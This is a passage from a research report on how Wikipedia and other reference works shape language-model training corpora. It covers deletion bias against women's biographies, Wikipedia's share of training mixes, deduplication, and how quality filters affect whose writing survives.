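| Dead, born in 1907 or later | 0.76 | 0.58 | 31% |
| Historical, born before 1907 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 78% |

The 78 percent figure is a large increase in a small risk, since even articles about historical women were nominated for deletion at little more than a third of the rate for articles about living men. The increase still matters for an encyclopedia's account of the past, where women are already scarcest. Articles about historical women may also be the hardest to defend, because the sources that would establish notability are often in print and difficult to find.

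The model does not control for a subject's occupation, the article's length and citations, or its author's experience, so these remain confounders. Occupation could matter a lot because women are roughly a quarter of the living people with biographies, but about half once athletes are left out. If athletes' articles attract few nominations, perhaps because Wikipedia has separate notability guidelines for some fields, some of that protection would appear in the model as an advantage of being male.

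The gap may also be partly due to inexperienced authors. A commenter on Bayer's review complained that drives to add articles about women bring in many weak ones by beginners. But these drives can't account for the whole gap, because Huq and Ciampaglia found that women's biographies had faced a higher risk of nomination for deletion since about 2006, nine years before Women in Red began.

### What happens after a nomination

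Among biographies nominated for deletion, those of women survived somewhat more often than those of men. Editors deleted 46 percent of the women's biographies and 52 percent of the men's. They kept 48 percent of the women's and 42 percent of the men's, counting debates that ended without consensus as kept.

Huq and Ciampaglia also report that debates ending in deletion took longer when the subject was a woman, even after they accounted for the number of participants and messages. They suggest that these cases were more disputed. The method may partly explain the finding, because it estimates how quickly debates move toward each verdict. If fewer debates about women end in deletion, the estimated rate of deletion can be lower even if each debate takes just as long.

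They interpret the whole pattern as hasty nomination followed by partial correction. That interpretation would be consistent with research by Worku and colleagues, who found no systematic bias in deletion decisions on articles of interest to men or to women. Their study did not examine how articles came to be nominated, so it cannot rule out bias at that stage.

Lemieux and colleagues found a difference in how editors justify deletion. Editors sometimes argue that it is "too soon" for an article because the person does not yet have enough independent coverage. Among women scholars, those with high coverage in search engines were more likely to lose their articles on this ground, but this was not true of men. Editors are applying the rule inconsistently if search coverage is a sound measure of notability. However, search results also include university pages, conference programmes and social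 media, which do not establish notability, so a scholar with many results may still fail the test.

Deletion treats men and women most clearly differently when biographies are merged or redirected. Most of these biographies are sent to an article that isn't about a person. But about 20 percent of the women who lost their own page this way ended up in a man's biography, while under 2 percent of the men ended up in a woman's. Huq and Ciampaglia shuffled the destinations at random 1,000 times and found that the larger number of men's biographies did not explain the difference. The number of people involved is small, roughly 270 women and at most about 70 men. Wikipedia's policy also tells editors to put information about a celebrity's relatives in the celebrity's article if the relatives are not notable themselves, and for most of history the relative with enough sources to be notable was usually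 a man. Facts about a woman may survive such a merge, but in an article about her husband or father.

Deletion debates do not change the overall gender balance of biographies much. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, debates at Articles for Deletion led to the removal of about 2.4 percent of biographies of women and 2.0 percent of biographies of men. These deletions lower women's share of biographies from 19.8 to 19.7 percent.

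The true effect could be larger. Huq and Ciampaglia's data exclude speedy and proposed deletions and lack 68 percent of the entries that went through Articles for Deletion, an unknown number of which are biographies. The data also can't show how many people stopped writing about women after their article was deleted. But deletion is often temporary. The data include 28,244 entries that editors had recreated after deletion. Editors three times deleted and restored the article on Clarice Phelps, a nuclear scientist who helped discover a chemical element.

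Biased deletion looks like a minor cause of women's absence from Wikipedia, and therefore from the training data that language models draw from it. Articles that nobody wrote and sources that never covered women matter much more.

### Articles written by AI

Editors now also delete text because of how it was produced. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write articles, to protect what IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) calls a "purely human-written corpus". Models trained on an encyclopedia partly written by earlier models would learn from those models' output as though it were an independent summary of the sources.

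Nobody knows exactly how much AI-written text had already got into Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by the charity Wiki Education, reports that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178 (5.8 percent) of 3,078 new articles from the charity's own programmes since 2022. The detector seems to raise few false alarms, since it flagged no student work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But the programmes train their participants, so the share among Wikipedia's other new articles could well be different.

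AI-written articles can look well sourced when they aren't. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the charity's technology chief, Sage Ross, explains that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage about a beetle species that cited real but off-topic German and French publications. The French one was about a different organism.

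The choice of sources may threaten an encyclopedia's range more directly. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who assigns Wikipedia writing to students, told the same Wiki Education panel that chatbots rely more on freely available web pages than on authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls. This is one teacher's observation, but if it holds generally, AI-written articles would mostly restate pages already in a training corpus, while a human editor with library access can add material that is not.

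Editors can speedily delete pages that show clear signs of machine generation. As 林 notes, a high detector score is not enough to justify deletion, because detectors make mistakes and human writers sometimes use the same phrasing as AI. Volunteers therefore check citations and editing histories by hand, and some AI-written text will surely remain.

### What a deletion takes out of a corpus

Deleting a Wikipedia article removes its current text and every earlier version from public view, though administrators can still read them. Later downloads of Wikipedia will not include the article, but developers may keep training models on copies made before the deletion for years. When editors merge an article into another instead, its text generally stays in the corpus, but in a shorter form and under the other article's title.

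Merging articles can reduce coverage of opinions as well as facts. When editors merge an article on a minority theory into the article on the mainstream view, the due weight rule limits the space the theory gets, and they may cut most of the explanation. Studies of deletion have concentrated on biographies, so it is much less clear how often minority views lose their own articles.

Deleting a Wikipedia article leaves its sources in place. Imagine a chemist with a 600-word Wikipedia article and 4,000 words of coverage in newspapers and journals, all of it online. If a developer trains a model on Wikipedia five times and on everything else once, the model trains on 7,000 words about her, counting repeats. Deleting the article cuts that to 4,000, a 43 percent drop, but a model could still learn every fact that the article took from those sources.

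Deleting a Wikipedia article removes a larger share of the online text about a subject when the subject has little other coverage. If the only other sources on a chemist are a printed obituary and a book, neither of them digitised, her Wikipedia article may be the only text about her that a web crawler can find. An article like this is also especially likely to be deleted if someone nominates it at Articles for Deletion, because an editor who searches the web for sources will find almost nothing.

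## How much of the training text comes from reference works?

Most recent large models with a published recipe take well under 1 percent of their training text directly from Wikipedia. The share used to be much higher. As Johnson and Lescak note, Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training data for BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. (Wikipedia and its sister projects are almost the only reference works that published recipes list by name, so the share of Britannica or Baidu Baike is largely unknown.)

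### GPT-3 and its successors

The best-known case of upweighting is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. English Wikipedia made up about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens in its corpus, or 0.6 percent. OpenAI sampled Wikipedia more heavily, so it supplied 3 percent of the training text, five times its share of the corpus.

About 9 billion of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on came from Wikipedia, which amounts to roughly three passes through the encyclopedia. OpenAI reported 3.4 passes, and the difference comes from rounding in the other figures. Filtered web pages made up more than 80 percent of the corpus but only 60 percent of the training tokens, which is less than half a pass. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore had nearly eight times the weight of a sentence on a filtered web page.

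Other early developers made similar choices. The Pile, a corpus that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020, repeated Wikipedia three times. That brought Wikipedia's share to 1.53 percent of the total, according to *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024). Wikipedia in 20 languages made up 4.5 percent of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023.

Training corpora then grew to trillions of tokens, outgrowing Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks and a training mix of 5.9 trillion. To match the encyclopedia's share in GPT-3, the developers would have had to repeat this text 48 times. They avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because repetition soon stops helping, and even seven passes would have produced a share of only 0.44 percent. They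 used about two thirds of the text once, for a share of 0.04 percent. They repeated other sources more, making about three passes through their code and four and a half through web pages about mathematics. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted the same corpus with a different tokenizer and also found a share of 0.04 percent.

Shares in other recent training mixes vary a lot. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier three-trillion-token corpus in which Wikipedia makes up about 0.1 percent. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that English Wikipedia makes up only 0.22 percent of the first training mix for their model, Soofi S, even though it is repeated five times. They give a share of 0.6 percent for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the chip company NVIDIA. Clayoquot and Bayer, in *Wikipedia's political bias*, report a much larger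 share for Comma, with 8.6 percent of its main training coming from wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, trained Comma entirely on openly licensed and public-domain text.

| Model or corpus | Year | Size of main training | Wikipedia text before repetition | Share | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300B tokens | 3B tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
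| The Pile | 2020 | 825 GiB before repetition | 6.4 GiB | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 1.4T tokens | 83 GB | 4.5% | about 2.5 |
| Dolma | 2024 | 3T tokens | about 4B tokens | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Comma | 2025 | 1T tokens | 57 GB (eight wikis) | 8.6% | 6 |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 5.9T tokens | 3.7B tokens | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 23.5T tokens | not given | 0.6% | not given |
| Soofi S | 2026 | 20T tokens | 10B tokens | 0.2% | about 4 |

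(Soofi S made about four passes instead of five because its main training ended before using up the mix.)

Comma's share is so high because copyright keeps most newspapers, recent books and web pages out of its corpus. The figure also covers eight Wikimedia projects, including Wiktionary and Wikisource, and the talk pages where editors argue about articles. Talk pages may well add to the range of views, since editors there defend claims that the articles leave out.

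Small research corpora also differ from commercial ones. Wikipedia makes up 6 percent of the 60-billion-token mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), but that is only 3.6 billion tokens, about as much Wikipedia text as Olmo 3's developers had. An experiment on a corpus of that size could easily overstate how much Wikipedia affects a model trained on trillions of tokens.

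A model can train on more Wikipedia text even as Wikipedia's share of the data falls. Nemotron 3 Nano's 0.6 percent comes to about 140 billion tokens, roughly 15 times GPT-3's 9 billion. That should help a model remember obscure facts that appear only in Wikipedia. The share probably matters more for the range of views, because it determines how much weight Wikipedia's account of a subject has relative to other accounts.

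A reference work's influence on how a model represents a subject depends on its share of the training text about that subject. Code makes up 35 percent of the training tokens in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but none of it provides an alternative to Wikipedia's account of the First World War. Wikipedia could supply 0.04 percent of a corpus and still supply most of its text about a minor historical figure. Published training recipes don't break down the shares by subject.

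### Wikipedia text under other names

The shares above count only what developers list as Wikipedia or a related wiki. Web data contains more Wikipedia text, because crawlers collect Wikipedia itself and sites that copy or quote it. A study that Clayoquot and Bayer discuss found that Wikipedia supplied 0.19 percent of the tokens in the dataset it analysed. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose four data sources do not include a separate copy of Wikipedia. About 80 percent of the model's text comes from the web, however, so it has probably trained on many Wikipedia articles anyway.

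Wikipedia can also influence which other pages a model trains on. The research mix with 6 percent Wikipedia took another 7.4 percent from Wikiref, a collection of web pages that Wikipedia articles cite. Wikipedia's editors had in effect chosen that part of the corpus too. (Quality filters trained on Wikipedia-like text can have a similar effect on a much larger scale.)

A newer source is synthetic text that other language models write from Wikipedia articles. Droste and colleagues used a dataset called SYNTH, whose creators turned 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles into more than 41 billion words, or about 700,000 words per article. SYNTH makes up 0.5 percent of Soofi S's first training mix, more than twice the share of English Wikipedia itself. The rewriting adds a lot of variety in wording but presumably much less in claims, and the added text draws on under 1 percent of Wikipedia's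 articles.

Rewritten articles can also pass from one developer to another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA cut the reference lists from English Wikipedia and had a Qwen model revise the articles for clarity and formatting. NVIDIA put the revised articles in a larger synthetic dataset, which Soofi S's developers repeated five times in their own training mix. The 0.22 percent figure doesn't include these articles. If they are about as long as the originals, they roughly double English Wikipedia's weight in that mix.

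Reuse in later stages of training probably matters more. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage, often called midtraining or annealing, that uses the text they consider best. Wikipedia's share usually rises at this point:

- In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it went from about 0.1 percent to 7.1 percent for the smaller of two models described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the developers reused the same Wikipedia text unchanged.
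- In Comma, the Wikimedia share went from 8.6 to 15.3 percent.
- In Nemotron 3 Nano, it went from 0.6 to 1.3 percent.

Wikipedia articles are not listed as a source in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, but the mix includes 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension exercises that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia in the whole first stage. The developers reason that a small but valuable source may have little effect among trillions of tokens and is better saved for midtraining. If they are right, the 0.04 percent figure greatly understates Wikipedia's influence on the finished model.

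### What deduplication removes

Copies of Wikipedia on other sites would add up quickly if developers kept them all, but most developers remove duplicates. Olmo 3's team did this to their web pages in three steps:

1. They deleted exact copies, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
2. They deleted near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers, which left 9.8 billion.
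3. They looked for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) that occurred more than once, and cut the repeats while keeping at least one copy.

The third step should catch a long quotation from Wikipedia inside a news article. However, the team describes comparing web pages only with one another, not with its separate copy of Wikipedia, so the same Wikipedia article could remain in both the web pages and that copy.

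Kandpal and colleagues compared documents across all their sources. They treated two documents as duplicates if more than 90 percent of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words or tokens) matched. This catches straightforward copies but misses lightly edited ones. A 1,000-word article has 981 overlapping runs of 20 words, and changing one word in the middle breaks 20 of them. Five such changes, spread out, break 100 runs and leave 89.8 percent intact, so the edited copy stays in the dataset. Translations, paraphrases and most synthetic text should escape detection just as easily.

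Some developers deliberately bring repetition back. *K2-V2* (2025) used the number of duplicates as a rough sign of quality, giving a web document with two to five duplicates a weight of 3 and one with more than 1,000 a weight of 10. Under this rule, a Wikipedia article that many sites had copied would regain some of its lost weight.

### What companies disclose

The leading commercial developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the training mixtures of their current models. Droste and colleagues say that even most releases of downloadable models document little more than a total token count. Published breakdowns may not list reference works separately. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts encyclopedias in an "Etc." row with news and other articles, and Beam's five categories could each contain some Wikipedia.

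Licensing deals are weak evidence of how much training text comes from reference works. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies fast, well-structured access to its content through Wikimedia Enterprise. In 2025, Clayoquot and Bayer wrote that the foundation kept its list of paying customers confidential, with a few exceptions, such as Google. It has since named others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A contract shows that a company wants Wikipedia's content, but the company may use it for search results or retrieval as well as training. The lack of a contract is even weaker evidence, because anyone can download Wikipedia for free.

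Public statements about Wikipedia's share can also mislead. The study that found a share of 0.19 percent ranked Wikipedia second, behind a collection of patents. That study was the basis for a 2023 claim by Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, that every large language model trains on Wikipedia and that it is "almost always the largest source of training data".

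Every leading model has probably trained on Wikipedia, since excluding it would take deliberate effort. Judging by openly published training recipes, its direct share of their pretraining data is probably below 1 percent, and higher in later stages. This is only a guess, and a company with better data of its own might rely on Wikipedia less.

### Experiments that change Wikipedia's weight

Researchers have tested how training on more or less Wikipedia affects a model, but they have mostly measured skill. *Dolma* compares models with one billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) trained on different mixes of text. Training on more repeats of research papers and Wikipedia made a model better at predicting the text of scientific papers. Because the test changed both sources together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from Wikipedia.

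Automatic methods for choosing a training mix can greatly increase Wikipedia's share. *Adaptive Data Optimization* lists weights for the Pile from one such method, DoReMi, which gave Wikipedia 10.7 percent instead of the default 1.5 percent. DoReMi chooses weights to improve a model's predictions across all the sources. That objective does not favour preserving minority views unless doing so also improves prediction.

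Olmo 3's team tested their Wikipedia exercises by adding 4.2 billion tokens of them to a short training run of 10 billion. Scores on a group of question-answering tests were nearly two points higher than after a run on web pages alone, mainly because of gains in reading comprehension. One of those tests, SQuAD, uses passages from Wikipedia, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the material.

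*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a removal experiment. Retraining a large model without each source would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tried to make an existing model, Llama-2-7B, forget one source at a time. They reversed the usual training step to make the target text less probable. Whenever the model's predictions on other text got worse, they paused and retrained it on that other text. They stopped when the model predicted the target text only as well as the original model had predicted a scrambled version of it.

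Zhao and colleagues first checked their method by removing only Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, but only from 5.4 to 6.1 on history. They then applied the method to 48 datasets and tested the resulting models on 31 benchmarks. Wikipedia was among the sources that mattered most for handling long texts. They suggest that it may also help a model connect different languages, because its editions cover many of the same subjects.

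None of those benchmarks counted the distinct claims or opinions in a model's answers. The method also may not reliably measure how training on Wikipedia affects that count, because a model that has forgotten Wikipedia may differ from one that never trained on it. The retraining text also included a web crawl that probably contained copies of some Wikipedia articles.

A more direct proposal is to simulate a world without Wikipedia by training two otherwise identical models, one with Wikipedia and one without, and comparing the Hill-Shannon diversity of their answers. Researchers would have to remove Wikipedia's articles, along with mirrors, exercises and synthetic rewrites made from them. They would also have to choose the replacement text, since books could give a very different result from more web pages. The model trained without Wikipedia would still learn from journalists and bloggers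 who had looked things up there.

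## How do quality filters make the rest of the corpus resemble reference works?

Wikipedia could still influence a corpus after a developer removed every Wikipedia article from it. Much of the web is spam, menus and lists of keywords, which quality filters are meant to remove. Simple rules, such as blocklists of web addresses, remove a lot of it. In *Olmo 3*, they removed 76 percent of the pages. Many developers then use a filter that compares each page with examples of good text, and for years those examples came mainly from Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Wikipedia articles usually make up less than 1 percent of recent training text, but a filter like this affects nearly all of the web text.

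### Training a filter on examples of good text

OpenAI described an influential early filter in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It works in five steps:

1. Choose positive examples. OpenAI used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
2. Choose negative examples. OpenAI used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
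3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI's classifier used only the words on a page, so it had no way to check whether the page was accurate.
4. Give every web page a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it closely resembles the positive examples.
5. Keep mostly the pages with high scores.

Many later filters have a fixed cutoff at the last step. OpenAI instead kept pages at random, with a probability that rose steeply with the score $s$:

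$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{(2-s)^{9}}$$

A page that scores 1 always stays, one that scores 0.9 has a 42 percent chance of staying, and one that scores 0.5 has a less than 3 percent chance.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the web consists of a million explanatory articles that score 0.9 and a million personal posts of the same length that score 0.7:

| | Explanatory articles | Personal posts |
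|---|---|---|
| Pages before filtering | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of staying | 42% | 9% |
| Pages after filtering | 424,000 | 94,000 |
| Share of the filtered corpus | 82% | 18% |

The corpus started with equal numbers of explanatory articles and personal posts, but now has more than four articles for every post. Its Hill-Shannon diversity, the effective number of equally common kinds of page, has fallen from 2 to about 1.6.

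The filter can also change the balance of opinion, even though it has no information about opinions. If 20 percent of the articles and 60 percent of the posts express a certain view, filtering reduces its share of all pages from 40 to 27 percent. If the view is equally common in articles and posts, its share stays the same. The filter reduces a view's share only if the people who hold it tend to differ from everyone else in how they write or what they write about.

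### Scoring pages by predictability

Another kind of filter needs no negative examples. The developers of *CCNet* (2019), a system for cleaning web text, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each web page. If the model gives the $n$ words of a page the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the page's perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

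A page on which every word has a probability of 1 in 200 has a perplexity of 200. Perplexity tends to be low for encyclopedic prose and high for slang, poetry and lists of product codes. A developer might keep only the lowest-perplexity third of pages.

Two filters can rank text very differently even when both are based on Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared how two such filters, a classifier and a perplexity filter, ranked 50 topics. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more strongly (0.86) with that of a program designed to detect whether a page is in English, perhaps because both gave low scores to pages with few ordinary sentences.

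### Whose writing passes?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The writers were of similar ages, and the researchers could match their schools' locations with census data on wealth, education and population.

Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. The average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following:

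- a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population living in urban areas
- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

These effects are small individually but add up. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than a school of the same size in an entirely rural county where 20 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Even so, all the factors in the regression together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

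The subject of an article made more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The filter would therefore remove a lot of personal writing, but it might well increase the share of political argument.

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between a quality filter's scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, which suggests that the filter does not mainly remove false claims. If it did, the loss of variety would be an improvement. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction.

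School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, so Lucy and colleagues looked at 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, then tested ten filters by removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages or keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10 percent of each occupation's pages would be removed in the first case and about 10 percent kept in the second. The table shows the occupations or roles with the largest shares of pages removed and kept.

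| Filter's positive examples | Largest share in the top tenth | Largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Wikipedia only | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |

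Each filter mostly kept the subjects that were common in its positive examples. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower overall. Some of the pages removed probably matter little for the range of views, since a home inspector's website may be mainly an advertisement. Individuals' websites generally scored higher than organisations', contrary to what Lucy and colleagues expected.

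The regional differences came largely from programs that detect English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with eastern Asia as pages associated with northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained local names that the program didn't recognise. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on these programs after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. A developer who stopped using Wikipedia as a standard could therefore still lose many of these pages.

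Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic detector to search 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that has its own grammar and that many Black Americans speak. Its share of documents was 200 times higher in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 (0.18 percent) than in FineWeb-Edu (0.0009 percent), a corpus of educational web pages.

The detector was unreliable, though. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had found in one corpus and saw features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Strict filters remove such lists too, so some of the 200-fold difference may come from removing spam.

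Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. Length may explain part of the gap, because the texts in African American Language were about a third shorter on average and some filters give longer pages higher scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their positive examples, so a lack of resemblance to Wikipedia can't be the main reason filters remove this kind of writing.

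### Filters for educational value and good answers

Many newer filters don't use Wikipedia as an example of good text. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on what schoolchildren learn so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it gave at least a 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, for example in *EngGPT2* (2026).

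Filtering made FineWeb-Edu resemble Wikipedia more closely. Models trained on it predicted Wikipedia text better than models trained on the unfiltered pages, but were worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English. Penedo and colleagues deliberately didn't remove test passages from the training data, so copies of Wikipedia articles that passed the filter may explain some of the improvement. The filter also increased the share of pages about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel.

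What counts as educational may depend on the language. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) built a similar filter for Romanian in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*. Food and dining made up about the same share of unfiltered pages in both languages, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, chose positive examples that looked more like a chatbot's answers. Half of their filter's training documents were a mixture of OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The filter kept the 10 percent of pages that most resembled them. They compared it with filters that used more traditional examples by training a model with 7 billion parameters on each filtered corpus. On a group of 22 tasks,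 where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the scores were:

| Positive examples | Score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic responses and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia only | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages only | 34.7 |

Developers who want higher scores therefore have a good reason to stop using Wikipedia as their standard. But the alternative may have a similar effect on the range of views, because an answer written for a beginner, like an encyclopedia article, usually condenses a subject into one account. When the positive examples are synthetic, the output of an earlier AI model also helps determine which text later models learn from.

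Newer filters also differ from each other and from older ones. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a DataComp-LM-style filter may learn to treat news articles as low quality because its negative examples include many well-written news articles. The GPT-3 filter, by contrast, gave news high scores. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM filters rated highly and found that the two sets shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites. A view that one filter mostly removes could therefore survive in a model trained on text chosen by another filter, or on the two corpora combined, as in *SmolLM2* (2025).

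### How much does filtering narrow the range of topics?

In *CuraWeb* (July 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the topics in several corpora. They used a classifier to sort 50 million documents from each corpus into 26 broad topics and 105 narrower ones. They reported diversity as entropy, and the table shows those figures converted to Hill-Shannon diversity.

| Corpus | Broad topics | Narrower topics |
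|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 21.7 | 60.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 70.9 |
| DataComp-LM | 19.8 | 69.6 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 67.4 |
| Dolma 3 (used for Olmo 3) | 17.0 | 65.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 44.5 |

FineWeb-Edu was the least diverse corpus by both measures, and its three largest broad topics made up 48 percent of its documents. But strict filtering does not always reduce diversity this much. The DataComp-LM filter also removes about nine tenths of the pages it scores, yet its corpus scored less than a tenth below Common Crawl for diversity of broad topics and above it for narrower ones. This may be because filters remove huge numbers of similar commercial pages, which leaves the remaining pages more evenly spread across topics.

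Li, Zhou and colleagues built CuraWeb and argue that other filters are too narrow, so they had an interest in the result. Still, two of CuraWeb's rivals outperform it in the table.

FineWeb-Edu could cover fewer topics than the web text it came from and still contain a wider range of opinions on some of them. It has a larger share of pages about history and politics, and people disagree more about those subjects than about hotel bookings.

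### The case for filtering

Filtering lets developers train better models with the same amount of computation. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on equal amounts of text from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a model on their filtered corpus, with some added code and mathematics. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks and took less than a sixth of the computation to train. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reported significant gains on eight tasks for Gemma 3 models of several sizes.

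Much of the benefit of filtering seems to come from removing bad pages, and not necessarily from making the web more like the positive examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering improved task performance without necessarily making models better at predicting text like those examples. Training on filtered web pages could even work better than training directly on that kind of text. A developer might be able to remove bad pages without removing so much unusual writing.

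Stricter filtering does not always produce better models. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models on equal amounts of text that a GPT-3-style filter had selected with varying strictness. Very aggressive filtering made the models worse at their tasks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models did better when trained on unfiltered text, if they trained for long enough. If that holds for the largest commercial models, their developers may have less reason to filter heavily.

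### Do filters remove opinions and facts?

The studies of quality filters mostly measure whose writing and which topics the filters remove. They don't show how many opinions or facts disappear from the corpus, or whether a model trained on the filtered text expresses fewer of them. For example, a filter might remove a rural student's article but keep thousands of pages that make the same argument.

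Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, come closer to measuring opinions. They used language models to classify samples from Olmo 3's main training corpus and its more heavily filtered midtraining corpus. Left- and right-leaning documents together made up 6.0 percent of the main sample and 4.9 percent of the midtraining sample. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents barely changed, from 1.77 to 1.66. They also found similar positions on eight policy issues across different pretraining corpora, and suggest that how developers select text may have only a limited effect on its overall politics.

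This comparison isn't a clean test of filtering, because the two stages also draw on different sources. It also measures tilt rather than narrowing.

A more direct test would be to count the distinct arguments across all web pages about one dispute, such as whether to build more nuclear power stations, before and after filtering. It would also need to count the pages that make each argument, because a model can still learn an argument that falls from 10,000 pages to 1,000 but may not learn one that falls from ten pages to one.

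## Does changing the source text change what a model says?

Training on reference works can narrow the range of views a model represents only if the training text affects its answers. The clearest test is to change that text in one known way, train the model again and compare the answers. Researchers have done this to study facts and political slant. Nobody seems to have done it to study how reference works affect the range of views, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

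### Taking facts out of the training text

The cleanest experiment is about plain facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained only on English text and code and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, using several versions of that text with different sentences missing. They then tested each model in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than four plausible wrong ones.

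| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Before any Persian training, the model scored 26.0 percent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference (last row), so having less text did not cause the drop.

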